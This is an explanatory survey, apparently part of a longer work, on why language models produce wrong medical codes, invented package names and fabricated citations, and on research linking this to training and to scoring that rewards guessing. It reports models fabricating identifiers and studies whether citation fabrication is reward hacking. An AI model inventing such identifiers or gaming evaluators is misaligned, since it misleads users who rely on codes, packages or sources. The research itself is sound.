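
### Diagnosis and billing codes

In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (2024), Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues took every code that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had used in a year. They gave models each code's official description and asked for the code. The codes came from ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM, the older and newer US versions of the International Classification of Diseases, and from CPT, which covers procedures. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 performed best. The table uses the published error counts to divide its answers into three groups.

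| Code system | Codes tested | Right code | Real code for something else | Code that doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM | 7,697 | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| ICD-10-CM | 15,950 | 34% | 54% | 12% |
| CPT | 3,673 | 50% | 47% | 3% |

Most of the wrong codes were real codes that belonged to something else. A program that checked only whether a code existed would have passed more than four-fifths of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes and 97% of its wrong ICD-9-CM codes.

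The errors were also far from random. The first three characters of an ICD code give the general category of disease, and later ones add detail. About 86% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes matched the right code for at least the first three characters, so the model usually got the category right and the detail wrong. For procedures, the most common wrong answer from nearly all the models was 84120, the code for a urine test for porphyrins. Soroush and colleagues found no pattern that explained which codes the models repeated.

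These error rates weight rare and common codes equally. In a sample of 200 ICD-10-CM codes that favoured the ones the hospitals used most, GPT-4 got 75.5% right, more than twice its score on the full list. The sample score would matter more to a hospital, but the full-list score better shows how much of the code book the model had learned.

Later studies report higher scores on narrower tasks. *AI integration in nephrology* reports that ChatGPT 4.0 chose the right ICD-10 code 99% of the time in kidney medicine. In *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation*, open models scored above 85% on urological tumours. Both tasks covered a small part of the ICD-10, which *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* puts at more than 74,000 codes. The same paper cites error rates of up to 20% for human coding, so models shouldn't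 be expected to be perfect.

Newer models still have trouble with difficult cases. In *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification*, GPT-5 scored 89.5% at assigning billing codes to a simplified set of radiology reports. On a harder sample of real reports, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 58.2%, the best result for a model without special training. The score penalises both missing and wrong codes. The models had to interpret each report before choosing codes, so some errors may come from misreading the report rather than failing to recall the code.

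### Terms that models know and numbers that they don't

Other researchers have distinguished between knowing a medical term and knowing its number. The Human Phenotype Ontology is a standard vocabulary of signs and symptoms that gives each term an arbitrary seven-digit code, such as HP:0001337 for tremor. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested two models on the codes for all 18,988 terms. GPT-4o got 8.8% right and the largest version of Llama 3.1 got 9.3%.

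Doctors often write terms such as "tremor" but rarely write their codes. On average, a search of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, returned 30,903 results for a term and 1.1 for its code. About 40% of the terms had never been used to describe a disease in the vocabulary's own database, and for these the models were right only 0.3% of the time. The implied figure for the rest is about 15%.

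Codes that begin with three zeros, about a third of the total, were right more often than others, even after Hier and colleagues allowed for how often people used each code. The researchers attribute this to the way models split numbers into tokens. Models also have only four other digits to get right in these codes, and the codes belong to the vocabulary's oldest entries if its editors assigned numbers in order.

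### Software packages

Unlike the other identifiers here, a software package has a readable name. Programmers install packages by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If the name is one letter off, the installation fails or the programmer gets a different package.

In the baseline study, *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. Few of the answers contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages the code needed. They compared the resulting 2.23 million package names with lists from the registries and found that 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open models. GPT-4's rate was 4.05%, close to the 4% that Ravichander and colleagues found with different prompts.

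Many of the invented package names recurred when the prompt was repeated. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Random token selection therefore can't explain all of these errors.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, reran the prompts on five newer models and found that they invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of package names. This suggests little progress since GPT-4, but the two studies collected names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements, whereas most names in the earlier study came from asking the model directly. The newer models could still have improved at one of these tasks.

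Checking import statements can produce false alarms because a package and the module it provides can have different names. Code that uses the image-processing package opencv-python, for example, imports it as "cv2", which a careless checker would count as invented. The November 2026 version of Churilov's paper corrects this and several other mistakes in earlier versions, and the corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. A similar mistake has a larger effect in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Eight models invented 24.7% of Python packages in that study, but the figure rises to 32.3% if modules that come with Python are counted as missing packages.

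The eight models in that study included very small ones, and one with about 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half the packages it named. The low rates in Churilov's paper therefore apply to leading models, not to every model that programmers use.

Refusals also affect the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among Churilov's five models, at 5.0%. But it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of prompts, so it had the lowest share of answers containing an invented name, at 2.2%.

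*Importing Phantoms* (2025) separates *natural* inventions, where the model comes up with the package name, from *induced* ones, where the user asks for a package that doesn't exist. Induced errors can be much more common. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a request for help with a non-existent npm package that fooled 16 of 17 models. One of them supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip. In this case the user supplied the false identifier and the model invented the text around it. The example was picked for its effect, so 16 of 17 should not be read as an error rate.

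### Arbitrary codes against readable names

If models recall arbitrary strings badly, they should do better on readable identifiers for the same things. Do and colleagues came close to testing this. They gave GPT-4 the names of nearly 4,000 human proteins and asked for each protein's accession number, an arbitrary code in a protein database, and its gene symbol, a short name such as NEFL for "neurofilament light chain". They also tested the phenotype codes and codes from the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary that includes terms for the parts of a cell.

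| Identifier | Form | Average results per identifier in PubMed Central | GPT-4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenotype code | Arbitrary | 1 | 8% |
| Gene Ontology code | Arbitrary | 17 | 33% |
| Protein accession number | Arbitrary | 29 | 46% |
| Gene symbol | Readable | 11,366 | 95% |

For the same proteins, GPT-4 was about twice as likely to give the right symbol as the right number. But the symbols appear in print almost 400 times as often, and accuracy rises with frequency throughout the table, so frequency alone could produce this ranking.

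Two further findings suggest that readability also matters. Accuracy on the three arbitrary codes rose with the number of times a code appeared in print, while accuracy on gene symbols did not, and GPT-4 got more than 80% right even for the rarest symbols. But those symbols had over 100 results each, more than the average accession number, so the comparison's main gap is that it includes no readable names as rare as the codes.

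Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, trained a small Llama model on 200 pairs of terms and identifiers from each of three vocabularies, then tested it on pairs they had held back. With Gene Ontology codes, 77% of the taught terms changed from wrong to right after training. Learning these arbitrary codes did not help the model with the held-back terms, of which only 0.7% changed from wrong to right and 1.8% changed from right to wrong.

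Training on gene symbols did carry over slightly to held-back proteins. When the model had to give a symbol for a held-back protein, 7.0% of answers changed from wrong to right and 4.6% from right to wrong. In the other direction, from symbol to protein, the figures were 13.9% and 6.0%. Pericharla and colleagues think the training may have brought out knowledge that the model already had. If so, the symbols' frequency helped here too. Arbitrariness can't be the whole explanation, because phenotype codes are no more arbitrary than Gene Ontology codes, yet the same training corrected only 2.5% of the phenotype codes it taught. The researchers attribute this to how rarely phenotype codes appear in print.

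Readable identifiers such as package names have their own weakness, because a model can assemble a plausible one from familiar parts. The five models in Churilov's study all invented the same 104 names, 54 of which were one character away from a registered package.

The package studies count only names that don't exist as errors, so a real package that is wrong for the job passes. By that standard, GPT-4 invented 4% of package names, 2% of ICD-9-CM codes, 3% of CPT codes and 12% of ICD-10-CM codes, so readable names were not clearly more reliable than arbitrary codes. If the code also has to be the right one, GPT-4 failed on at least half the codes in each medical system, but the package studies have no equivalent figure. Medical code systems use so many of the possible codes that a slightly wrong code is usually another real one. A slightly wrong package name more often doesn't exist, and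 a registry lookup will catch it unless somebody has since registered the name.

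## Why models recall arbitrary strings badly

Whether they were writing court citations, DOIs or billing codes, the models in these studies usually got the format right and the variable part wrong. Four premises together explain most of this:

1. Models see each format so often in training that they learn it almost perfectly.
2. The variable part follows no rule, so a model can produce it reliably only by memorising it.
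3. Most individual identifiers appear rarely in training text.
4. One wrong character makes the whole identifier wrong.

### A correct format around a wrong value

After ChatGPT wrote "925 F.3d" in its citation for *Varghese*, it would have given nearly all the probability for what came next to numbers, because a page number almost always follows in legal text. If a model has memorised the page, most of that probability goes to one number; otherwise it spreads over many numbers, and the software picks one of them. The result looks like a page number either way, so a reader can't tell whether the model recalled it or guessed.

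Whole references can go wrong in the same way. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* describes invented references in which every field looks correct on its own. Some paired a plausible journal or conference with a title that never appeared there. Others had titles that were near-paraphrases of real ones.

It is harder to establish how rarely identifiers appear in training data, because the leading developers don't publish that data. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, assembled records of 1.92 million papers published up to 2019. The median paper had 7 citations, and 37% had two or fewer. For a sample of about 6,000, they searched two public collections of training text for the title together with the first author's name. Papers with four or fewer citations averaged close to zero matches. The search missed titles with different capitalisation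 or punctuation, so the true counts must be higher. But a paper's DOI and page numbers presumably appear even less often than its title.

Long identifiers are hard to reproduce because every character has to be right. If a model has an independent 97% chance of getting each digit right, it gets a ten-digit string entirely right about 74% of the time (0.97^10) and a twenty-digit string about 54% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, because a model writes from left to right and builds on what it has already written, so one wrong digit can lead to others. GPT-4's wrong diagnosis codes, for example, mostly began correctly and went wrong in the later characters.

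An error of this size does less harm in prose than in an identifier, because the substituted word is often a synonym or a more general term that leaves the sentence true.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a theorem about facts that a model can't work out from other facts, such as a post saying that someone had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. The theorem assumes ideal training data, with no false statements and at most one such fact in each document.

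The proof builds on a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a naturalist has recorded 1,000 animals, and 300 of them belong to species recorded only once. That 30% share is a good estimate of the chance that the next animal will belong to a species not yet recorded. Similarly, if 30% of the facts in a training set appear only once, about 30% of the facts in new text of the same kind will be missing from the training set.

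The other ingredient is *calibration*, meaning that a model's probabilities match how often things occur in real text. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about as much probability as they have in real text, here 30%. Nearly all of that 30% goes to falsehoods, because the model can't distinguish true unseen statements from plausible false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous.

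The simplest version of the theorem holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ S − M − 300 × (F ÷ H) − 7 ÷ √n

S is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n, the number of training documents. M measures how badly calibrated the model is, F is the number of true facts of the relevant kind, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods. The theorem also assumes that, on average, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

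Suppose 300,000 facts each appear exactly once in a million documents, and there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact. Then S is 30%, the term with F and H is 0.03 percentage points, and the last term is 0.7 points. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore hallucinate at least 29.3% of the facts it generates. If its miscalibration is 10 points, the minimum drops to 19.3%.

The theorem is most useful for long identifiers, because they have so many possible wrong values. A seven-digit code has nearly ten million, so the term with F and H is close to zero. A birthday has only 364, which raises that term to 82 percentage points and makes the bound nearly useless.

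Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with the hallucination rate ending well below 100%.

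They also tried to reduce hallucination by making calibration worse. In one small neural network, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. These models were trained on invented biographies, so the results support the theorem's general direction but don't predict error rates for real DOIs.

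### Why references are an awkward case

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) generalised the theorem. *Nature* published a revised version the following year as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The generalised theorem relates a model's error rate when writing statements to its error rate when judging them. Suppose someone mixes valid statements with an equal number of random errors and asks which are which. Any language model can sort them if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, less a few terms that are usually small. A model that misjudges 10% of the statements should therefore make errors in at least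 about 20% of what it writes.

For arbitrary facts, the new version again gives a minimum error rate close to the share of facts seen once in training, and it also allows for questions and for answers such as "I don't know". If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model, one trained only to predict text, should get at least about 20% wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, because every capital appears many times. Kalai and colleagues also showed that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the share seen once, so the minimum can't be raised much. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, adds further lower bounds.

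Neither theorem was meant to explain invented references. Kalai and Vempala expected most publications to appear several times in training text, since even an uncited paper is usually listed on its authors' web pages and in several indexes. They concluded that, statistically, models do not have to invent titles. Kalai and colleagues agree, and suggest that the cause may be how neural networks represent information, since a network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

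This reasoning is about titles, though, and an identifier is a separate fact. A web page may list a paper by title and journal without its DOI, and a news report may name a lawsuit without its docket number. A paper's title could therefore appear twenty times in the training text and its DOI only once. The near-zero counts for little-cited papers suggest that even titles may be rarer than Kalai and Vempala assumed. Nobody seems to have counted how often DOIs or docket numbers appear in a real training set, so it is unclear whether the theorem covers them.

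### Citation counts and accurate recall

If rarity is the problem, models should recall famous papers better than obscure ones. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1, without a search tool, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer-science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described real papers but contained errors, and 17 were invented.

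For 81 real papers, Niimi scored how closely the generated reference resembled the true one. The correlation between this score and the logarithm of the paper's citation count was 0.75. On the fitted line, the score rose by about 0.2 for each tenfold increase in citations, where a score of 1 is a near-perfect match. But a reference can score high even when the details that matter for identifiers are wrong. One with invented co-authors, journal, volume and pages scored 0.798.

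An extended version, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), examined individual fields in the 68 partly wrong references. Titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volumes and page numbers remained unreliable even for more famous papers. We would expect this order from how often people mention each detail outside reference lists.

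According to Niimi, memorisation starts at about 90 citations and near-verbatim recall at 1,248. These thresholds come from a small sample in which half the papers had more than 818 citations, and 1,248 is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the group with near-perfect scores. Recall was also unreliable above that level. Of the four faulty references that Niimi prints in full, one is to a paper with 3,143 citations and two are to papers with more than 12,000.

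Publication years showed almost no relationship with citations, which is surprising because models can often infer the year. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year from when the topic was popular. A simpler explanation may be the prompt, which asked for recent papers and included a template with the year 2023. All four printed errors give the year as 2023, although the papers date from 2020 to 2022.

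These errors also show a model combining a rule with a guess. One citation lists a 2020 article in *Communications of the ACM* under volume 66, the correct volume for 2023, instead of volume 63. Another lists a paper under volume 36 of the NeurIPS proceedings, also correct for 2023. Both give the wrong page numbers. ChatGPT's invented court citations in *Mata v. Avianca* had the same pattern.

The *Communications* error also shows that repetition alone doesn't guarantee accurate recall. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 merged them into a non-existent paper with a subtitle typical of a survey, "A Review and New Perspectives". Niimi calls this *memory interference*. Both papers are very widely cited, so their similarity probably caused the error.

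### Thirteen models and forty fields

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, asking 13 models, each from a different developer, for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science. They searched bibliographic databases and the web for the titles of the resulting 331,809 references. About half had no close match. The share without a match ranged from 14.23% for a DeepSeek model to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The models dated from December 2024 to September 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better.

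The average rate across models also varied by subject. It was 28.80% for research on language processing and 80.19% for digital libraries. Xu and colleagues didn't compare these rates with citation counts, but the real papers that appeared most often in the models' output were famous, such as those that introduced the image-analysis network U-Net and retrieval-augmented generation.

Real references also recurred more consistently when the researchers repeated a request. We would expect this if a model recalls real references and guesses the others, because guesses can differ each time. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page that explains Kalai's work, reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all of them wrong. Repetition is an imperfect test, however, since many invented software package names recur across runs, perhaps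 because only a few combinations of familiar words sound right.

The share of invalid references rose from 27.61% of those dated 2000 to 98.75% of those dated 2025. Recent papers have had less time to appear in training text, which fits the premise that rarity hurts recall. But the models chose the dates of the papers they invented, so a tendency to make them look recent would produce the same trend.

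Xu and colleagues varied the number of references per request and, separately, turned on web search together with instructions to reason step by step. Neither change had a consistent effect, and they concluded that the models lacked the necessary bibliographic knowledge. That conclusion is reasonable for recall, but search can still help, as it prevented most of the reference failures in *HalluHard*. Turning on a search tool doesn't ensure that a model looks up each of the thirty references it lists. The prompt could also matter. Every reference that Grok 4 gave for artificial intelligence was invalid, mostly because it combined parts of the example papers in the prompt.

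### Strings that models do memorise

Models do memorise many arbitrary strings. GPT-4.1 reproduced the page range (6840–6851) of a well-known 2020 paper on image generation, and the names of another famous paper's twelve authors. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, a 2024 experimental study, models learned random strings of 256 tokens, even when the researchers placed them at random positions inside ordinary text, and they memorised more random strings more easily than less random ones.

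Both results depend on repetition, because the models in that study saw the same string many times while the text around it changed. In *Memorization for Good* (2023), which used language models to encrypt messages, models needed between about 50 and 134 passes, on average, to memorise 300-token extracts from news articles, depending on the prompt. The paper also cites earlier findings that models memorise more when they are larger, when the text appears more often, and when the prompt is longer. A docket number that appears once or twice in training is repeated far less often than the text in these experiments.

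The objection does require a change to the account. Arbitrary strings aren't necessarily harder to store than other text, but a model that remembers only part of one can't infer the rest. We should therefore expect models to recall arbitrary strings badly when they are rare in the training data and well when they appear often.

Models also often get author lists wrong, even though these aren't codes. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. The error rate was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. The measure gives partial credit, so strict scoring of whole lists can't explain the high rates. For example, if a paper has four authors and the model names two of them plus two other people, the error rate is 67%, because four of the six names are wrong or missing.

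The account fits author lists as well as codes. A model has to know the co-authors' names, just as it has to know a page number, and most lists appear rarely. The fourth premise applies less strictly, because a list with one wrong name is still mostly right.

However, when Zhong and colleagues turned the task into a multiple-choice test, the models' performance suggested that most failures came from being unable to retrieve the names, not from never having learned them. Similarly, in Dahl and colleagues' legal test, GPT-4 recognised far more Supreme Court cases than it could cite. Multiple choice is easier than recall, and a model can sometimes find the answer by ruling out the others. Still, models seem to retain rare facts well enough to recognise them but not well enough to reproduce the exact string.

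### Familiar names and unknown details

Weak recall alone doesn't explain why a model invents an identifier instead of declining to answer. This may happen partly because models detect whether a name is familiar, and a model can recognize a name without having stored the requested detail.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of this inside two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and one version of Llama 3.1. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into patterns, called features, that people can often interpret. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. The best of these features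 showed this pattern for all four kinds of name.

The researchers then changed the strength of these features. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly all of 100 test questions, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models. These results show that the features influence the models' answers and are not just a by-product of recognising a name.

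A reference can seem familiar to a model because its author or subject is often much better known than the reference itself. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Asked the same question about a less prominent researcher, it said it couldn't name one with confidence. In Karpathy's case, features linked to familiar names were weakly active and inhibited the features that normally lead the model to decline. When the researchers suppressed the familiar-name features strongly enough, the model declined.

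This is one example from one model, and Ferrando and colleagues didn't test references. But it fits cases in which a model attributes a nonexistent paper to a real researcher. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) found a similar shortcut in a small Llama model that had a document to work from. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on whether the same names appeared in the question and the document, and much less on how it had produced the answer.

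### Tests that reward a guess

Even if a model can detect that it doesn't know something, the usual tests give it no reason to say so. On most benchmarks, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

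They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column below gives the score per 100 questions if each wrong answer loses one point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy score, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and scored 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Previously, GPT-5-mini had been right on 43% of the questions it answered. Assuming those answers stayed much the same, only about 9% of its extra answers were right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

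Kalai and colleagues also tested a safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy (from 49% to 36% for Grok 4), so a developer who judged models by accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. The researchers recommend stating the penalty in existing benchmarks, though they acknowledge that people rarely give chatbots a scoring rule.

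The scoring argument shows that developers have an incentive to prefer models that guess, but not how much of today's hallucination results from that incentive. The argument is especially strong for references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out that an evaluator who doesn't check a citation can't tell a fabricated one from a real one. An unchecked fabrication can therefore earn full credit, unlike a wrong guess on a short-answer test.

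## Why models write a reference they cannot recall

Poor recall explains why an identifier is wrong. But a model that can't recall an identifier could also leave it out or decline, as Claude Opus 4.8 did for about half the requests in Topaz and colleagues' test, so poor recall alone doesn't explain why a model writes one anyway.

A model could write a reference it cannot recall for at least three reasons. The user may have asked for sources. *Post-training*, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, may favour answers that look well supported, in addition to the general reward for guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe. The output format may also leave no room to express doubt, since only a number makes sense after "925 F.3d", and software may reject a form with an empty DOI field.

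### The same questions under four prompts

The most direct test is Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, published in November 2026. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure, as a model would if it earned credit for fake citations that nobody checked. Naboulsi publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

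The study used 900 questions in three equal groups. One group was about well-known papers and court cases, another was about real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and the last was about works that don't exist, so any citation in reply would be false. Each group drew equally on US federal case law, medicine and a mix of other sciences.

Naboulsi put the questions to twelve open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. They were three base models and, for each one, three later versions from successive stages of post-training. Every model answered every question under four prompts:

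- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations
- the question with a request for a thorough answer of at least three paragraphs, without any mention of sources
- the question with an instruction to admit uncertainty instead of guessing at a source.

This produced 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, and an answer with no citations counted as clean.

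For the post-trained models, asking for citations raised the estimated share of fabricated answers from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking only for a longer answer raised it to about 45%, so the extra length explains little of the effect. Naboulsi's original scoring plan gives a smaller rise, from 31.7% to 57.2%, because it counted as real some citations that a later recheck found to be fabricated. Under both scorings, asking for citations had a clearly larger effect than asking for length.

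The next table gives the raw share of fabricated answers for each group of questions. It includes the base models, which lower most of the figures.

| Questions about | Question alone | Citations requested | Long answer requested | Uncertainty permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known works | 16% | 45% | 14% | 11% |
| Little-cited works | 29% | 51% | 30% | 8% |
| Non-existent works | 55% | 61% | 68% | 14% |

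Asking for citations made the most difference on questions about well-known works, which the models were most likely to remember. This may be because the models had to give at least two citations. A question about one famous paper has an obvious first citation but no obvious second one, and a single fabricated citation fails the whole answer. If 40% of citations were false, independently of one another, then 40% of answers with one citation would fail, compared with 64% of answers with two.

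When asked to cite, the models averaged 1.48 citations per answer instead of 0.87. In a later analysis of fifteen models, Naboulsi measured how much more the request affected post-trained models than base models. The odds ratio was 6.75, where 1 would mean no difference, and it fell to 2.28 after adjustment for the number of citations. Much of the effect therefore came from citing more, though apparently not all of it. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent effect from varying the number of references they requested.

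Instructing the models to admit uncertainty reduced fabrication in every group, partly because they cited less. Only 32% of answers cited anything, down from 68% when the prompt was the question alone. But the published totals also imply that, among answers with citations, the share containing a fabrication fell from about a half to about a third, so the models were somewhat more likely to drop false citations than real ones. They must have had some usable information about which citations were doubtful, but they didn't use it until the prompt told them to.

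### What each stage of training changed

Post-training starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train a model to imitate example answers. In the next stage, *preference training*, they train it to favour the better-rated of two answers. Developers also trained the final versions of the two Llama-based families below with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The table combines all four prompts. The last row for each family is calculated from the other published figures.

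| Model family | Share of answers | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 13B | With any citation | 5% | 55% | 76% | 76% |
| OLMo-2, 13B | With a fabricated citation | 3% | 34% | 49% | 49% |
| OLMo-2, 13B | Fabricated, among those that cite | 62% | 62% | 64% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | With any citation | 21% | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | With a fabricated citation | 9% | 36% | 51% | 53% |
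| Llama 3.1, 8B | Fabricated, among those that cite | 44% | 57% | 63% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | With any citation | 19% | 67% | 84% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | With a fabricated citation | 9% | 29% | 41% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | Fabricated, among those that cite | 48% | 42% | 48% | 48% |

Post-training raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation four- to fifteenfold. Fine-tuning on examples accounted for 60% to 68% of the rise, preference training for most of the rest, and the last stage added almost nothing. Reward hacking doesn't easily explain this pattern, because fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples and involves no reward. The model could still have picked up the habit from the examples if the people or models that wrote them cited freely.

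In two of the three families, post-training mostly made the models cite more often, while the share of citing answers that contained a fabrication hardly changed. In the smaller Llama family, that share rose from 44% to 65%. The base figures are uncertain, especially for OLMo-2, whose base model cited something in only about 190 of its 3,600 answers.

Base models often ignore instructions and rarely cite anything, so their low fabrication rates don't show that they are cautious. When the prompt asked for citations, the three base models' estimated fabrication rate fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mainly because they stopped citing.

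A fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved differently. Its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, much like a post-trained model's. Naboulsi doesn't know why. Some developers include instruction-style text in the training data for base models, which would produce this behaviour, but the study didn't test that explanation. The model was one of three from the registered plan that Naboulsi added after the main analysis. With all three included, the post-trained models' rate still rose by almost the same amount, from 35.2% to 74.9%.

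### A prediction that failed

Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply with training for little-cited works. A real source exists for those questions, but the model probably can't recall it, so inventing one would help most there if the model had learned to look well sourced. If the model fabricated citations only because it couldn't produce correct ones, it should treat little-cited and non-existent works alike.

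Fabrication about little-cited works rose from an estimated 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final ones, but it rose about as steeply for well-known works, contrary to the prediction. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had registered, so the result was inconclusive. With fifteen models, the chance was 83%, and the difference was again not significant and was slightly in the opposite direction. Post-training seems to have given models a general habit of citing, regardless of how hard the source is to recall.

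Naboulsi also tested whether an evaluator with no information about whether the cited works existed would reward the habit. The evaluator was a small statistical model that used four surface features of an answer: the number of citations, their formatting, how plausible the authors looked, and how plausible the journals looked. Given pairs of answers from OLMo-2's base and final versions, it chose the final version's answer 86% of the time.

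This preference came almost entirely from the number of citations. When both answers in a pair had the same number, the evaluator preferred the post-trained one 51.6% of the time, and most of those pairs were ties. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that convincing author names and journal titles fool an evaluator. Half of the answers in the evaluator's training data came from post-trained models, so it may have learned to recognise them. The experiment shows that a crude scoring rule could favour models that fabricate more, but not that any developer used such a rule.

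The study tested models with between 8 and 72 billion parameters, none of them a leading commercial system. The percentages also depend on an imperfect automatic check of which citations were real, so the differences between prompts are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

### Asking for recent work, and telling a model not to cite

In a larger study, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models, mostly smaller and mid-range ones, for references on topics from structural engineering, AI, biomedicine and climate science. Of the references given for significant advances from 2020 to 2025, 74.1% failed the study's check, compared with 55.0% of those given for the most important and influential papers. All ten models did worse on recent work, by between 12 and 24 percentage points.

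Poor recall of recent papers probably explains much of the gap, but the prompts also made conflicting demands. They told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed and to list at least eight, which a model confident about only five couldn't do. GPT-5-mini had the lowest overall failure rate, 11.4%, and gave about 3,600 references, while the eight models from other families or generations each gave between 6,800 and 9,000. Naser suggests that GPT-5-mini may have learned to cite only when it is highly confident.

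Both percentages probably greatly overstate how often the models invented references. The check rejected any reference whose match with a database record scored below 80 out of 100, and 58% of the rejected references scored between 65 and 79. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 references in that range, it classified 71 as real. Counting them as real lowers the ten models' overall failure rates from 11–57% to 9–24%.

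Naser also reports that the models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that explicitly told them not to cite papers, authors or references. Naser concludes that requests to cite cause the fabrication, but the result shows only that the models can obey an instruction not to cite. The study didn't test what they do when nobody mentions citations. Naboulsi's plain questions came closer to testing that, and 68% of the answers cited something, although questions about particular papers and cases invite a citation.

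### Forms with required fields

Programs often need a model's answer in a fixed structure, so developers give the model a *schema*, a list of fields to fill in and the kinds of value each one accepts. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how schemas affect honesty by asking thirteen models questions that the inputs did not contain enough information to answer. In one set, the models saw social media posts with counts of likes and replies, but not the text of the replies, and were asked how people had reacted. The models answered in ordinary prose, with a schema that accepted "insufficient evidence" or a blank in every field, and with a schema that required an answer in every field. The table gives the share of responses that made up a reaction.

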